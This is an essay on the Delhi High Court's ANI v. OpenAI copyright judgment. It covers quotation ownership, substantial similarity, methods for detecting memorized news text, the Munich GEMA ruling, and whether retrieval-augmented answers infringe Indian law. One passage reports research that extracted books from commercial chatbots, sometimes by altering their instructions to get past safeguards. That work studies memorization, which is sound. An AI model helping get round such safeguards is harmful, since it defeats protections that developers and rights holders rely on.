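| Sportstar | "This silver is as good as gold for us" | "The boy who got gold (Nadeem), he is also our boy" |
| The News International | "silver is also equal to gold" | "is also like our son" |

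The translators had choices. "My child", "our boy" and "like our son" differ in warmth, and only the last turns her claim into a comparison. But the sentences are short and plain, and there are few natural ways to put them into English. The merger doctrine would have let the judge hold that one such sentence gets little or no protection, without suggesting that ANI has no rights in its translation of a long interview.

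ANI's appeal again asserts its right to translate its works, according to Hindustan Times' *ANI moves Delhi high court division bench in OpenAI case*, so the court may revisit the issue.

Ownership of quotations matters beyond this example because seven of the eight headlines the judge listed when comparing publication dates quote someone, such as Omar Abdullah on the hijacking or Monty Panesar on the best spin bowler. If speakers own what they say, ANI's copyright in stories like these covers mainly the linking text, the selection and order of the quotations, and perhaps the translation. A chatbot that took only the quotations might then reproduce the most interesting part of a story without copying anything ANI's copyright covers, unless it also copied their selection and order.

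### A part or the whole?

Section 14 of the Copyright Act gives the owner exclusive rights over a work "or any substantial part thereof". Justice Bansal nevertheless counted it against ANI that ChatGPT had not reproduced the rest of the article. He read *R.G. Anand* as requiring a comparison of whole works and quoted *Star India v. Leo Burnett*, in which the Bombay High Court refused to let a plaintiff split its work into parts and compare each with the alleged copy. The Delhi High Court had followed that ruling in 2023, in a case against the film company Yash Raj Films.

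The rule makes sense because a plaintiff who can choose the passages can make almost any two works on one subject look alike. A judge also has to know the whole article to decide whether the part taken from it is substantial.

Reading the whole article helps a court judge whether the copied part is substantial, but comparing the whole answer with the whole article is a different test, and it can miss substantial copying. ChatGPT could copy the three best paragraphs of a forty-paragraph investigation and surround them with background of its own, so that the answer overall was quite unlike the original. This test would leave those paragraphs unprotected even if they were a substantial part of the article, which Section 14 protects.

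The passage the judge quoted from *Leo Burnett* doesn't go that far, because in it the Bombay High Court expressly left open whether copying one striking scene could amount to substantial copying of a film. This is the question that matters most for chatbots, which are more likely to repeat a passage than an entire work.

ChatGPT's added commentary should not have counted for much either. Under *R.G. Anand*, broad differences between two works can defeat a claim if the similarities are incidental, as they may be when two writers choose the same theme. The similarity is not incidental when ChatGPT takes a quotation from a web page, and adding a paragraph of explanation doesn't make the quotation less of a copy.

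Justice Bansal could have reached the same result by considering only the part that ChatGPT took. That part was a fragment of one quotation, and if Saroj Devi owned the words, it contained hardly any of ANI's expression. His finding on ownership therefore matters more to the result than his comparison of the whole works, and it is the finding ANI most needs to overturn if it wants to rely on this example again.

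### The four headlines

The other illustration that the judge examined was ChatGPT's list of four one-sentence updates from ANI's website. In paragraph 113, Justice Bansal set the items beside the titles of the corresponding ANI stories. The main wording was as follows:

| ANI's title | ChatGPT's item | Details in the item but not in the title |
|---|---|---|
| "Delhi Court grants bail to Durgesh Pathak" | "Durgesh Pathak has been granted bail by the Rouse Avenue Court" | Pathak's party; which court |
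| "Indian indices opened in green" after US inflation eased | "Indian stock markets saw a positive opening, buoyed by a global rally" | The global rally; the month of the inflation data |
| "two corridors" of the Bangalore metro's third phase, "for 44.65 km with 31 stations" | "two elevated corridors covering 44.65 km with 31 stations" | That the corridors are elevated |
| "Delhi HC issues notice to NADA on Bajrang Punia's plea challenging his suspension" | "a notice being issued to the National Anti-Doping Agency" | That Punia is a wrestler; the agency's full name |

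The judge correctly found the wording substantially different. The longest phrase in common is "44.65 km with 31 stations". The merger doctrine would have settled the matter here too, because there are very few ways to state a railway's length and number of stations. ChatGPT also left things out. The full title about Pathak's bail adds that the court had extended the custody of Arvind Kejriwal, another politician, but ChatGPT's item doesn't mention him.

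The last column of the table shows that ChatGPT's items include details that the titles lack. The model's training data might have included the fact that Punia is a wrestler, but it could hardly have included that day's global rally. ChatGPT probably drew on the text of the stories or on extracts from a search service. Its sentence about the stock markets could therefore have closely followed the opening line of ANI's story, and a comparison with the title would not have revealed this. ANI had filed the full stories, but the judgment sets out only the titles.

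The judge could reply that paragraph 115 states his conclusion about the articles and the responses "as a whole". ANI could also have shown him a matching sentence, but the judgment does not mention one. Each item is a single sentence, so any copying would have been slight unless one sentence can be a substantial part of a news story.

Justice Bansal examined the headlines even though ANI's counsel had not argued them, but he declined to examine the remaining seven illustrations because counsel had not argued those either. OpenAI's counsel had given him a note contending that none of ChatGPT's answers in the plaint was identical or substantially similar to ANI's articles, and ANI did not rebut it. So for most of the plaint, the finding of no substantial copying depends on OpenAI's unrebutted note rather than on a comparison that the judge set out himself.

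The judge analysed only one interview, which was fair to ANI. The agency had the burden of proof and had chosen the examples, and a judge doesn't have to construct a plaintiff's argument from its documents. ANI presumably put forward its best example at the hearings. But a single interview makes the judgment weak authority on what ChatGPT does with interviews in general.

### A higher threshold for news

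ANI also argued for a less demanding test, under which "probative similarity" would be enough. In American law, this means likeness that serves as evidence of copying. ANI cited *Positive Black Talk v. Cash Money Records* (2004), an American case about a song. Justice Bansal replied in paragraph 122 that a news article usually involves less creativity than a song, since its purpose is to report what happened, and that the threshold for substantial similarity should therefore be higher for news. OpenAI had argued the same, citing *Feist*.

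Courts are careful about finding copying in news because two accurate reports of a bail hearing will name the same politician and the same court, and a low threshold would let the first agency to publish stop the others. The law already deals with this by leaving facts out of the comparison. If a judge removes the facts, removes the quotations because they belong to the speakers, and then requires an unusually close match in what remains, the factual nature of the agency's work counts against it twice. A judge could avoid this by treating the higher threshold as a consequence of removing the facts rather than as an extra requirement. Justice Bansal didn't explain which he meant, and he didn't need to, since he found so little of ANI's expression in the answers.

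ANI and the Digital News Publishers Association relied on two European cases that point towards stronger protection. In *Infopaq International v. Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the defendant had copied short extracts from news articles. In *Newspaper Licensing Agency v. Meltwater* (2010), the High Court in London held that the defendants had infringed copyright by reproducing headlines and extracts from news articles. Justice Bansal distinguished both cases in a single paragraph, writing that those defendants had provided verbatim extracts, while ChatGPT had not substantially reproduced ANI's works. He treated the Associated Press's American case against Meltwater in much the same way.

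For the headlines this is convincing. ChatGPT reworded all four, so a ruling that protects headlines against verbatim copying would not have helped ANI.

The judge's distinction between this case and the European cases is less convincing for the interview. Part of ChatGPT's second answer was a short verbatim extract, and the European cases suggest that a short extract can be enough to infringe. ANI cited them to settle that question, and the judge assumed an answer to it when he replied that there was no substantial reproduction. He could have argued that foreign courts may be applying quite different statutes, as he had warned at the start of the judgment, but he did not do so here. His distinction can still hold if the extract contained only Saroj Devi's expression. If ANI owns the English wording of her remarks, an appeal court would have to decide whether part of one translated quotation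 is a substantial part of a news article.

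## How can memorized news text be detected and proved?

To prove that OpenAI's models had memorized its articles, ANI would have needed older stories and a different kind of test. In the usual test, called extraction, researchers give a model the first part of a passage that they know or suspect was in its training data and see whether it produces the rest. If the continuation is long enough, and neither the prompt nor a web search supplied it, it must have come from the model's parameters.

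### The probability of a passage

The standard passage is 100 tokens long. The first 50 form the prefix, which goes into the prompt, and the last 50 form the suffix, which the model has to reproduce exactly. In the simplest version the software always chooses the most probable next token, so the model either passes or fails. Because ChatGPT's answers vary, the same prompt may bring out a memorized passage on one occasion and not on the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated how likely a model was to produce the whole suffix:

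*P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀*

Each *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token after the prefix and all the correct tokens before it.

Suppose an investigator gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 2019 ANI report. The table shows what happens if the model assigns the same probability to each of the next 50 correct tokens.

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of all 50 in a row | Runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the passage |
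|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | About 60 per cent | 4 |
| 0.9 | About 0.5 per cent | About 580 |
| 0.5 | Less than 1 in a quadrillion | More than 3 quadrillion |

If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, ten runs would almost certainly reproduce the passage at least once. At 0.9 per token, ten runs would fail to reproduce it about 19 times out of 20, even though a model that predicts 50 tokens of a news report that well has very probably memorized them. A few screenshots without a match are therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized the text.

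An outsider testing ChatGPT generally has to estimate this probability by repeating the prompt and counting the matches. OpenAI could calculate it directly by running the passage through the model once, without generating any text. If the suit reaches trial, that calculation would take less work and be more informative than thousands of chats.

### How long does a match have to be?

A fluent model will sometimes produce the same few words as a reporter without having memorized them. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum length for a match as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The ferry sentence has 17 words, so by this standard an exact copy of it would not be enough on its own to show memorization.

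*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading short matches can be. It tested OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the model's training cut-off and 5,000 from entries dated after it. The later passages were controls, meaning text the model could not have memorized. When the model had to reproduce only 10 tokens, it did so for 7.54 per cent of the older passages, but the controls gave a false-positive rate of 1.84 per cent. Coincidence could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the one matching control turned out to contain text the model had probably seen. The longer test finds far fewer passages, but nearly all of them are memorized text.

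The prompt can also reveal the text that the model is supposed to recall. OLMo 2 repeated old and new passages equally often when the researchers told it to repeat them. A detailed summary can have a similar effect, because a good model may rebuild some of the original phrases from the names and events in it. Cooper makes this criticism of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reports that specially trained models could reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of some books. The paper put plot summaries in its prompts and counted matches of only five words. Cooper published the critique after actual and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the paper in copyright suits.

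The 37-word minimum is a scientific standard, not a legal one. A court might find that 20 words are a substantial part of a short news report, or that a long match consists mostly of quotations ANI doesn't own. *FictionalQA* (2025) also distinguishes verbatim memorization from factual memorization, in which a model retains only the facts in a text. Copyright doesn't protect those facts.

### Averages hide the books that models know by heart

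Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied their method to 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They moved through each book about 10 characters at a time and counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of producing its suffix. Most models memorized little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, even though the extraction rate for random passages from the whole collection was about 0.6 per cent.

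The same model's figure for *Sandman Slim* was below 0.4 per cent. The novel's author, Richard Kadrey, was among the writers who sued Meta, and Justice Bansal quoted evidence from that suit to show how little text Llama regurgitates. The evidence was probably accurate for those writers' books, but it did not reliably indicate how much Llama had memorized of other writers' work.

The researchers also tested Llama on four books published after its training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1 per cent threshold.

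Commercial chatbots are harder to test, because their developers train them to refuse some requests and filter their answers. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover books from four of them in 2025, sometimes by altering their instructions to get past the safeguards. They recovered the following shares of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word:

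| Model | Share recovered | Did they have to get past safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 per cent | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 per cent | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 per cent | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 per cent | Yes, with about 20 times as many attempts as Claude |

These figures aren't a ranking of the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. Most of the experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low score may reflect good safeguards rather than an absence of memorized text. The experiment can't show which.

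A model may also have memorized text that users could rarely extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent was likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. ANI could use a figure like the first to argue that the model's parameters contain its articles, but a figure like the second matters more for the claim about outputs because it is closer to what a user might see.

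### Does this apply to news?

Much of the best evidence concerns books, but *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (Freeman, Rippe and colleagues, 2024) tested articles from The New York Times. The study used 99 articles the newspaper had submitted as evidence against OpenAI, 100 others published by late December 2022, and 90 published after the models were trained. In the simplest test of GPT-4, the longest exact match averaged 65 characters for the articles in evidence and 33 for the other old articles.

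Sixty-five characters is only about a dozen words, so the average is far from proof of memorization. The gap between the groups suggests memorization, but the newspaper had chosen its articles as examples of it, so they can't represent its whole archive.

According to *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), the newspaper had alleged much longer copies, in which ChatGPT was given the start of an article and continued it for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. Freeman and colleagues could not reproduce those results. They suggested that the models might have changed since the suit, or that the newspaper had not described its whole method. They also found that OpenAI used refusals and filters to stop verbatim copies.

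Those safeguards may conceal a good deal of memorized text. Cooper recounts a 2024 experiment in which Javi Rando trained ChatGPT further through OpenAI's developer interface and then extracted passages of New York Times articles from it. The public did not use this altered model, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary answers. But it suggests that the original parameters held news text that ordinary answers did not reveal.

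ANI's best argument is still syndication, because it duplicates text. Freeman and colleagues write that Lee and colleagues (2022) identified duplicated training text as the main known cause of memorization, and that Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that larger models memorize more. In their own tests, Freeman and colleagues likewise retrieved heavily duplicated text most easily and found that memorization rose markedly in models with more than 100 billion parameters.

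Based on these findings, OpenAI's models have probably memorized no long passages from most of ANI's archive, but they may have memorized parts of stories that dozens of subscribers published unchanged and kept online for years. The number of subscribers who published a story isn't enough to tell which stories were memorized, because OpenAI removes duplicates before training. Copies that newspapers shortened or lightly edited may be harder for its software to recognise, and so more likely to stay in the training data.

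A match would not prove where the model learned the text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, and still extracted four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations that appear all over the web, including lines from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Similarly, a model might have learned a minister's statement from a rival agency. But if the match is ANI's own narrative, the wording is ANI's whichever subscriber's page the crawler copied.

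None of these researchers tested ANI's stories or measured how often ordinary users receive memorized news. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many copies of each ANI story remained after duplicates were removed.

### A test that would separate memory from retrieval

A fair test would use two sets of ANI stories, one published before the earliest disputed training cut-off and one published after the latest. The stories in both sets should be similar in length, subject and the number of sites that carried them. The tester would test each set first with web search off and then with it on.

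| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Stories from before the cut-off | A long match is evidence of memorization | A long match could come from the parameters or a fetched page |
| Stories from after the cut-off | A long match suggests a fault in the test or a wrong cut-off date | A long match is evidence of retrieval |

ANI's examples belong in the bottom right of this table, but ANI needed evidence from the top left to support its claim of memorization. The bottom-left group is a control for checking the method. If the model continues an article it cannot have seen, the prompt may have revealed the words, search may still have been running, or the article may repeat older material. Testers should therefore remove old quotations and standard background paragraphs from the controls.

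Each story needs to be tested with two kinds of prompt. An ordinary question, such as what ANI reported about the late ferry, shows what a reader would receive. Entering the story's opening tests memorization better, but few readers would do that. A court would need the two results separately, because a passage that appears only after the opening is entered is better evidence that the model stored the text than that ANI's readership was harmed.

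The tester should fix the number of runs and the minimum match length in advance, and report every run, including refusals. A blocked answer is inconclusive. OpenAI could remove that uncertainty by testing the model without its filters under the court's supervision.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also give a formula for deciding whether a story's score is high enough:

*p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (number of controls + 1)*

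The score can be the probability the model gives the suffix or, for an outsider, the share of runs that reproduced it. If an old story scores higher than all of 199 controls, the p-value is 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5 per cent. But if ANI tested 1,000 old stories, it should expect about five to score that high by chance even if the model had memorized none of them. ANI would therefore need more controls or a clear overall difference between the old and new stories. Twenty long matches among 1,000 old stories and none among 1,000 new ones would be very hard to explain as coincidence.

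A story that fails the test may still be stored in the model's parameters, since a different prompt might make the model reproduce it. ANI can therefore use the test to prove memorization, but OpenAI can't use a failed test to disprove it.

### How GEMA proved its case

GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, used a simpler version of this test against OpenAI. The case concerned the lyrics of nine songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". According to the judgment of 11 November 2025, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the lyrics had been in the training data for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so GEMA didn't have to prove that OpenAI had used them.

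GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, and then for the chorus or particular verses. They tested GPT-4 in the ordinary chatbot and GPT-4o through custom versions of ChatGPT with web search switched off. The Munich Regional Court recorded that no search took place in any of these chats. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from the German service in April 2025, so the screenshots preserved evidence that GEMA might have struggled to get again.

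The Munich judgment describes the answers as altered versions of the lyrics, although the Delhi High Court wrote of repeated verbatim reproduction. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that the model had invented some text, mostly at the beginning or end, but the songs remained recognisable. The Munich court thought the matches were too long and complex to be coincidence. Because the lyrics were in the training data and search was excluded, memorization was the only plausible explanation left, even without controls.

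The court then held that the lyrics memorized in the model's parameters were themselves a copy. GEMA did not have to identify a separate file, because the work was physically fixed in the model and a user could make it perceptible again. Germany's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, covered copies made in preparing the training data but not the copy in the model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers to GEMA's simple questions, though it accepted that a user who provokes a copy may be responsible instead.

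It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and answers, to disclose its use of them and the resulting revenue, and to pay damages. It dismissed the rest of the claim. Each breach could cost OpenAI up to 250,000 euros.

Justice Bansal distinguished the GEMA case because GEMA had excluded search and used non-adversarial prompts, and because ANI's articles came out after training had ended. The dates and the exclusion of search are good reasons, but the prompts differ much less than he suggests. GEMA's lawyers had set up the custom versions of ChatGPT as experts that knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them "korrekt und vollständig" (correctly and completely). That is at least as pointed as ANI's request to be told "exactly" what Saroj Devi had said. If ANI's wording was adversarial, so was part of GEMA's test, although the plain GPT-4 chats would not be.

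OpenAI has appealed to the Higher Regional Court of Munich, and the official text lists the appeal but no decision date. In April 2026, Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported OpenAI's objection that the court misunderstood how models work.

### Are the parameters a copy?

A week before the GEMA ruling, the High Court in London had taken a different view of model weights, or parameters. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), a photo agency sued the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, claiming among other things that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the United Kingdom. The High Court rejected this claim because the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, even though training on photographs had changed the weights.

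The Munich Regional Court ruled on GEMA's case against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026, a week after the Delhi judgment. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court kept to its own view and again treated memorization in the model as reproduction. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some of the original data, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

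The Munich ruling conflicts with *Getty*, but less directly than The Freelance claims. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy if making it had involved copying, regardless of what the model retained. It did not argue that the weights contained its photographs. GEMA had answers that reproduced its songs, so the Munich court had evidence of retention that the London court did not.

The comparison with an MP3 is persuasive for a passage that a model can reproduce, because a recording that has lost some detail is still a copy. But it doesn't make the model a copy of everything in its training data, because nobody can recover most of that data from the model. A publisher who relies on the Munich reasoning therefore has to prove memorization work by work.

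Justice Bansal did not need to choose between these views because he found no evidence of memorization. Indian law counts electronic storage as reproduction, so it might favour the Munich approach if ANI ever produces such evidence. OpenAI could still argue that fair dealing covers a copy that results from training.

### What 20 million conversations can show

Researchers' tests show what a model can be made to produce, but not how often the public sees it. Better evidence of that may come from American news publishers' lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

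A sample that large can reveal fairly rare events. If one conversation in a million contained a long passage from the publishers' articles, the sample should include about 20 such conversations. If the sample contained none, the true rate would very probably be below one in 6.7 million, which could still mean up to 150 such conversations in every billion.

The logs are much less useful for finding out what a model's parameters hold. They contain only what users asked for and what OpenAI's safeguards let through, and most articles in a newspaper's archive will not have come up. They can show whether text came from memory or retrieval only if they also record which model answered and whether it ran a search. Text from an old article in an answer from a model without search would be good evidence of memorization, unless the user had pasted it into the prompt.

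ANI is not a party to the New York litigation, and a worldwide sample of conversations may contain very little about its stories. A similar sample of Indian conversations could help either side in Delhi. If tests extracted ANI's stories from the models but almost no users had received them, ANI would have evidence that the parameters contained copies, while OpenAI could show that ANI had probably lost few readers to them.

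## Could an answer built from retrieved text infringe Indian copyright?

An answer built from retrieved text can infringe if it repeats a substantial part of the page that ChatGPT fetched. If the answer repeats nothing from the page, it is less clear whether OpenAI infringes, because its software may still have copied the whole page to write the answer. Justice Bansal didn't decide either point in general, and found only that the answers ANI showed him were too unlike its articles to infringe. His reasons for excusing OpenAI's training copies don't apply well to copies made for retrieval.

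### What the court decided about retrieval

Two passages of the judgment seem to conflict. In paragraph 84, Justice Bansal inferred that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) had probably produced the answers, but noted that ANI had not pleaded that RAG outputs infringe, although its counsel had referred to RAG in argument. In paragraph 271, he nevertheless appears to have decided the point, giving his provisional view that the outputs ChatGPT generated using RAG did not infringe.

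The passages are compatible because ANI's output claim doesn't depend on RAG. ANI pleaded that particular answers reproduced particular articles, and a judge can test that by comparing the texts, wherever the words came from. In paragraph 271, the court bases its finding on that comparison, concluding that the outputs "were not substantially similar to ANI's original literary works". The finding therefore covers only the answers in the plaint. Intepat reads the two paragraphs the same way.

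ANI had not pleaded a claim about retrieval itself, such as that OpenAI copies ANI's pages when it indexes or fetches them. Adarsh Ramanujan, an adviser to the court, had argued that the question of retrieval should go to trial for that reason. Paragraph 84 is consistent with his advice. Paragraph 271 is worded more loosely, and a defendant in another case could quote it without the court's reason to make it look like a ruling that RAG never infringes.

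Comparing the texts also can't show whether OpenAI made unlawful copies while producing an answer. Suppose the invented report about the Karwar ferry is 300 words long, and ChatGPT fetches all of it and replies, "A lost anchor delayed the Karwar ferry by eleven hours." That reply contains nothing that ANI owns, but the model's context held all 300 words of the report.

### The provisions that apply

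The Indian statute has no rule that names chatbots or search engines, so its general provisions apply to each step of retrieval. The definitions in the table come from India Code's *The Copyright Act, 1957* (1957), the government's official edition.

| Provision | Key words | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Section 14(a)(i), reproduction | "including the storing of it in any medium by electronic means" | Index, context and answer |
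| Section 2(ff), communication to the public | "available for being seen or heard or otherwise enjoyed by the public" | Answer |
| Section 2(a), adaptation | "any abridgement"; "re-arrangement or alteration" | Answer |
| Section 52(1)(b), exception for transient storage | "purely in the technical process" | Context |
| Section 52(1)(c), exception for links | "electronic links, access or integration" | Index |
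| Section 52(1)(a)(i), fair dealing | "private or personal use, including research" | Index and context |
| Section 52(1)(a)(iii), fair dealing | "the reporting of current events and current affairs" | Answer |

Because section 14 requires a substantial part for every right, copying, displaying or adapting a trivial part of an article infringes none of them.

### Indexing the page

A search service that keeps the text of ANI's ferry report in its index has stored the work electronically. Under Justice Bansal's reading of section 14, that storage is reproduction however long the copy lasts, and the purpose of the storage makes no difference at this stage. If another company runs the index, that company makes the copy, and ANI would have to show why OpenAI is responsible for it.

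Vishno Sudheendra, in the *ANI v OpenAI* commentary on the hearings, argues that retrieval copies nothing that copyright protects. The system converts text into vectors, which record statistical relationships between words, and uses them to find relevant passages. He regards this as non-expressive use, meaning that the work is used for information about its language rather than for its wording, and thinks it is no different from training. A reader commenting on the post went further, arguing that the developer stores nothing because retrieval-augmented generation draws on material that others already host on the internet.

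Neither argument covers the text that the software has to give the model. Vectors can help the software find the ferry report, but the model needs the report's words to summarise it. Anyone who fetches a page from somebody else's server also makes a copy on their own, however briefly. Even for the vectors, the non-expressive argument conflicts with Justice Bansal's view that purpose doesn't affect whether storage is reproduction. OpenAI would therefore need an exception in section 52.

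The closest match is the exception for links, which protects "transient or incidental storage" to provide links, access or integration. This describes much of what a search index does. Storage can be incidental without being brief, so an index entry that lasts for months might still qualify. ChatGPT's search answers include links, which OpenAI emphasised in court.

The exception is less secure for an index that exists mainly to supply text for answers. The link is then secondary, and OpenAI would need "integration" to include blending retrieved text into new prose. The statute doesn't define the word. It more naturally refers to connecting a user to material that stays where it is, such as a video embedded in a web page, because the same clause mentions links and access. A court that accepted Justice Bansal's broad reading of section 52 might still extend the exception to chatbots.

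This protection also has three limits. It ends if the right holder has expressly prohibited the links, access or integration. It doesn't apply if the person responsible knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that the stored copy is an infringing one. And when a copyright owner complains in writing, the person responsible must stop facilitating access for 21 days, and may then resume unless a court has ordered otherwise. Those 21 days cover much of the useful life of a news report.

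ANI had not blocked OpenAI's crawlers, but suing to cut off ChatGPT's access to its works looks like an express prohibition. Whether ANI had prohibited access before the suit is less clear. According to Mint's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI’s reply on ANI plea*, ANI's counsel told the appeal judges that OpenAI had volunteered not to take content from ANI's website from 11 September 2024. Five of the eight articles in Justice Bansal's table appeared after that date. If counsel's date is right and the promise covered search, ChatGPT must have got any text from those five elsewhere, perhaps from a subscriber's website. The exception depends on whether the right holder, rather than the website's owner, has prohibited access, so ANI could argue that its objection extends to licensed copies on other sites.

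Justice Bansal mentioned the links exception only to show that Parliament could write a condition about infringing copies when it wanted one, and he did not apply the exception to ChatGPT.

### Fetching the page into the model's context

When the software puts text from the ferry report into the model's context, it makes another electronic copy. OpenAI can argue that a sentence or two is not a substantial part of the report, but it can't argue this if the software copies the full report, even if the answer is short.

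OpenAI's natural defence is the exception for transient storage. In the Copyright Office's text of section 52, clause (b) covers transient or incidental storage "purely in the technical process of electronic transmission or communication to the public". This easily covers a web browser, which must store a page temporarily to display it and has no other use for the copy. OpenAI could argue that the context works in much the same way, since the software needs the text for a few seconds and can then discard it.

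The word "purely" is a problem for OpenAI because a language model uses the fetched page as material for a different text, whereas a browser only passes it on. The more ChatGPT rewords the ferry report, the harder it is to describe the fetched copy as a technical step in transmitting that report. If ChatGPT delivers the report nearly verbatim, the fetched copy fits the exception better, but the answer itself is then likely to infringe, and clause (b) protects only the storage.

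Commentators and counsel have discussed this exception mostly in connection with training. Mahajan (2025), in *[Part II] ANI v. Open AI*, argued that it is a weak defence for generative AI because of how these systems process and store data. Ramanujan also thought that temporary training copies fell outside it. Justice Bansal did not have to decide this, because he had already excused the training copies as fair dealing. OpenAI has a better case for retrieval than for training in one respect, since a retrieved passage may stay in the context for a single answer, while a training dataset may be kept for years. But if the passage stays in the context throughout a long conversation, or OpenAI keeps it in its logs, it is harder to call the copy "transient".

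A court could avoid the problem by treating the fetched copy as fair dealing for research. That depends on whether the reasoning about training also covers fetched copies, which is a separate question from what the user sees.

### Did ANI argue communication to the public?

Two commentaries on the judgment suggest that ANI missed an argument. According to the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz's blog, TechnoLlama, the judge commented that RAG could be communication to the public, but ANI never argued it. In LiveLaw's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, Krishna Ravi Srinivas and Feba Sara Vinu write that ANI did not press the issue, and that the court noted it but left it undecided because ANI had not properly pleaded it.

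In paragraph 75 of the judgment, Justice Bansal accepted that he had to examine both reproduction and communication to the public. He had already listed communication to the public as one of ANI's two relevant rights in paragraph 71. In paragraph 74, he recorded ANI's case that ChatGPT generates answers from memorized articles and that the articles "are communicated to the public". He then included both rights in the test he set out in paragraph 97, before applying it.

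ANI therefore did argue communication to the public, but for memorized text, and its plaint did not cover retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Srinivas and Vinu are right that nobody properly argued that RAG communicates works to the public, and the judge did not comment on whether it does.

He also never analysed communication separately. In paragraph 125, he rejected the whole output claim because he had found no substantial reproduction. This reasoning was sound for the answers he examined, since an answer that contains no substantial part of ANI's article can't communicate one either.

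### Showing the answer to the user

Section 2(ff) defines communication to the public broadly, as making a work available by any means of display or diffusion other than issuing physical copies. People may receive the work at places and times they choose, and nobody need actually see or hear it. A song on a streaming service is therefore communicated to the public even if each listener plays it alone or nobody has played it yet.

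Suppose ChatGPT answers a question about the ferry by quoting six paragraphs of ANI's report. ANI would argue that this is the same as streaming, because anyone in India can open ChatGPT, ask the question and read the paragraphs. On that argument, it would not matter that each conversation is private, just as it does not matter that a listener streams a song through headphones.

OpenAI could reply that a streaming service offers everyone the same recording, while ChatGPT generates a new answer for each user. An answer that only one person receives is hard to describe as available to the public.

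That reply works for a paraphrase but not for a quotation, because the definition concerns the availability of the work, and the work is ANI's report, not ChatGPT's answer. If the six paragraphs appear in most answers to that question, it doesn't matter that the introductory sentence changes each time. If they appeared once in a thousand answers, ANI would have a weaker case that OpenAI had made them available to the public, although the single answer could still be a reproduction.

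A work is communicated when it is made available "for being seen or heard or otherwise enjoyed", even if nobody actually sees it. ANI could also argue, then, that OpenAI communicates the ferry report as soon as its search system can reach it, before any user asks. But a report that only the software can read, and that users receive only as a one-line summary, is not available to them in that sense.

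Guadamuz thinks RAG is not communication to the public, but his post on the judgment doesn't explain why. In a paper funded by Google, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) reach a similar conclusion under European law for summaries that paraphrase press articles. Such summaries are the easiest case for OpenAI, and the conclusion doesn't apply to a chatbot that displays long passages of the articles it retrieves.

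Srinivas and Vinu regard the question as open and arguably harder than memorization. They point out that communication to the public doesn't depend on what happened in training or on proof that the defendant stored the work. They ask whether a chatbot that retrieves news is like a person who reads an article and summarises it, or like an unlicensed intermediary who delivers it. The answer probably varies with the output. A chatbot is like the person when it reports the ferry's delay in its own words, and like the intermediary when it sends six paragraphs of ANI's prose.

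They are right that ANI could bring this claim without investigating the model's training. ANI would still have to compare texts to show that a substantial part of its work reached the public. But the evidence would be on the user's screen in India, so ANI would not need to know who runs the search index or how long a copy stayed on an American server. It would also be very hard for OpenAI to defend as private use text that it had made available to the public.

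OpenAI might try to shift responsibility to the user who asked. Section 51 covers both doing an infringing act and allowing, for profit, a place to be used for an infringing communication, but only the second has a defence of ignorance. Sudheendra notes that in *MySpace v. Super Cassettes*, a case about a social network, the Delhi High Court required actual awareness of infringement rather than a general suspicion. That standard would help a company whose users upload the material. In retrieval, however, OpenAI's own software searches for the page, chooses the passages and generates the answer, so a court would have good reason to treat OpenAI as the one who communicates. OpenAI could not then defend itself by showing that it didn't know what the page contained.

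### Is a summary an abridgement?

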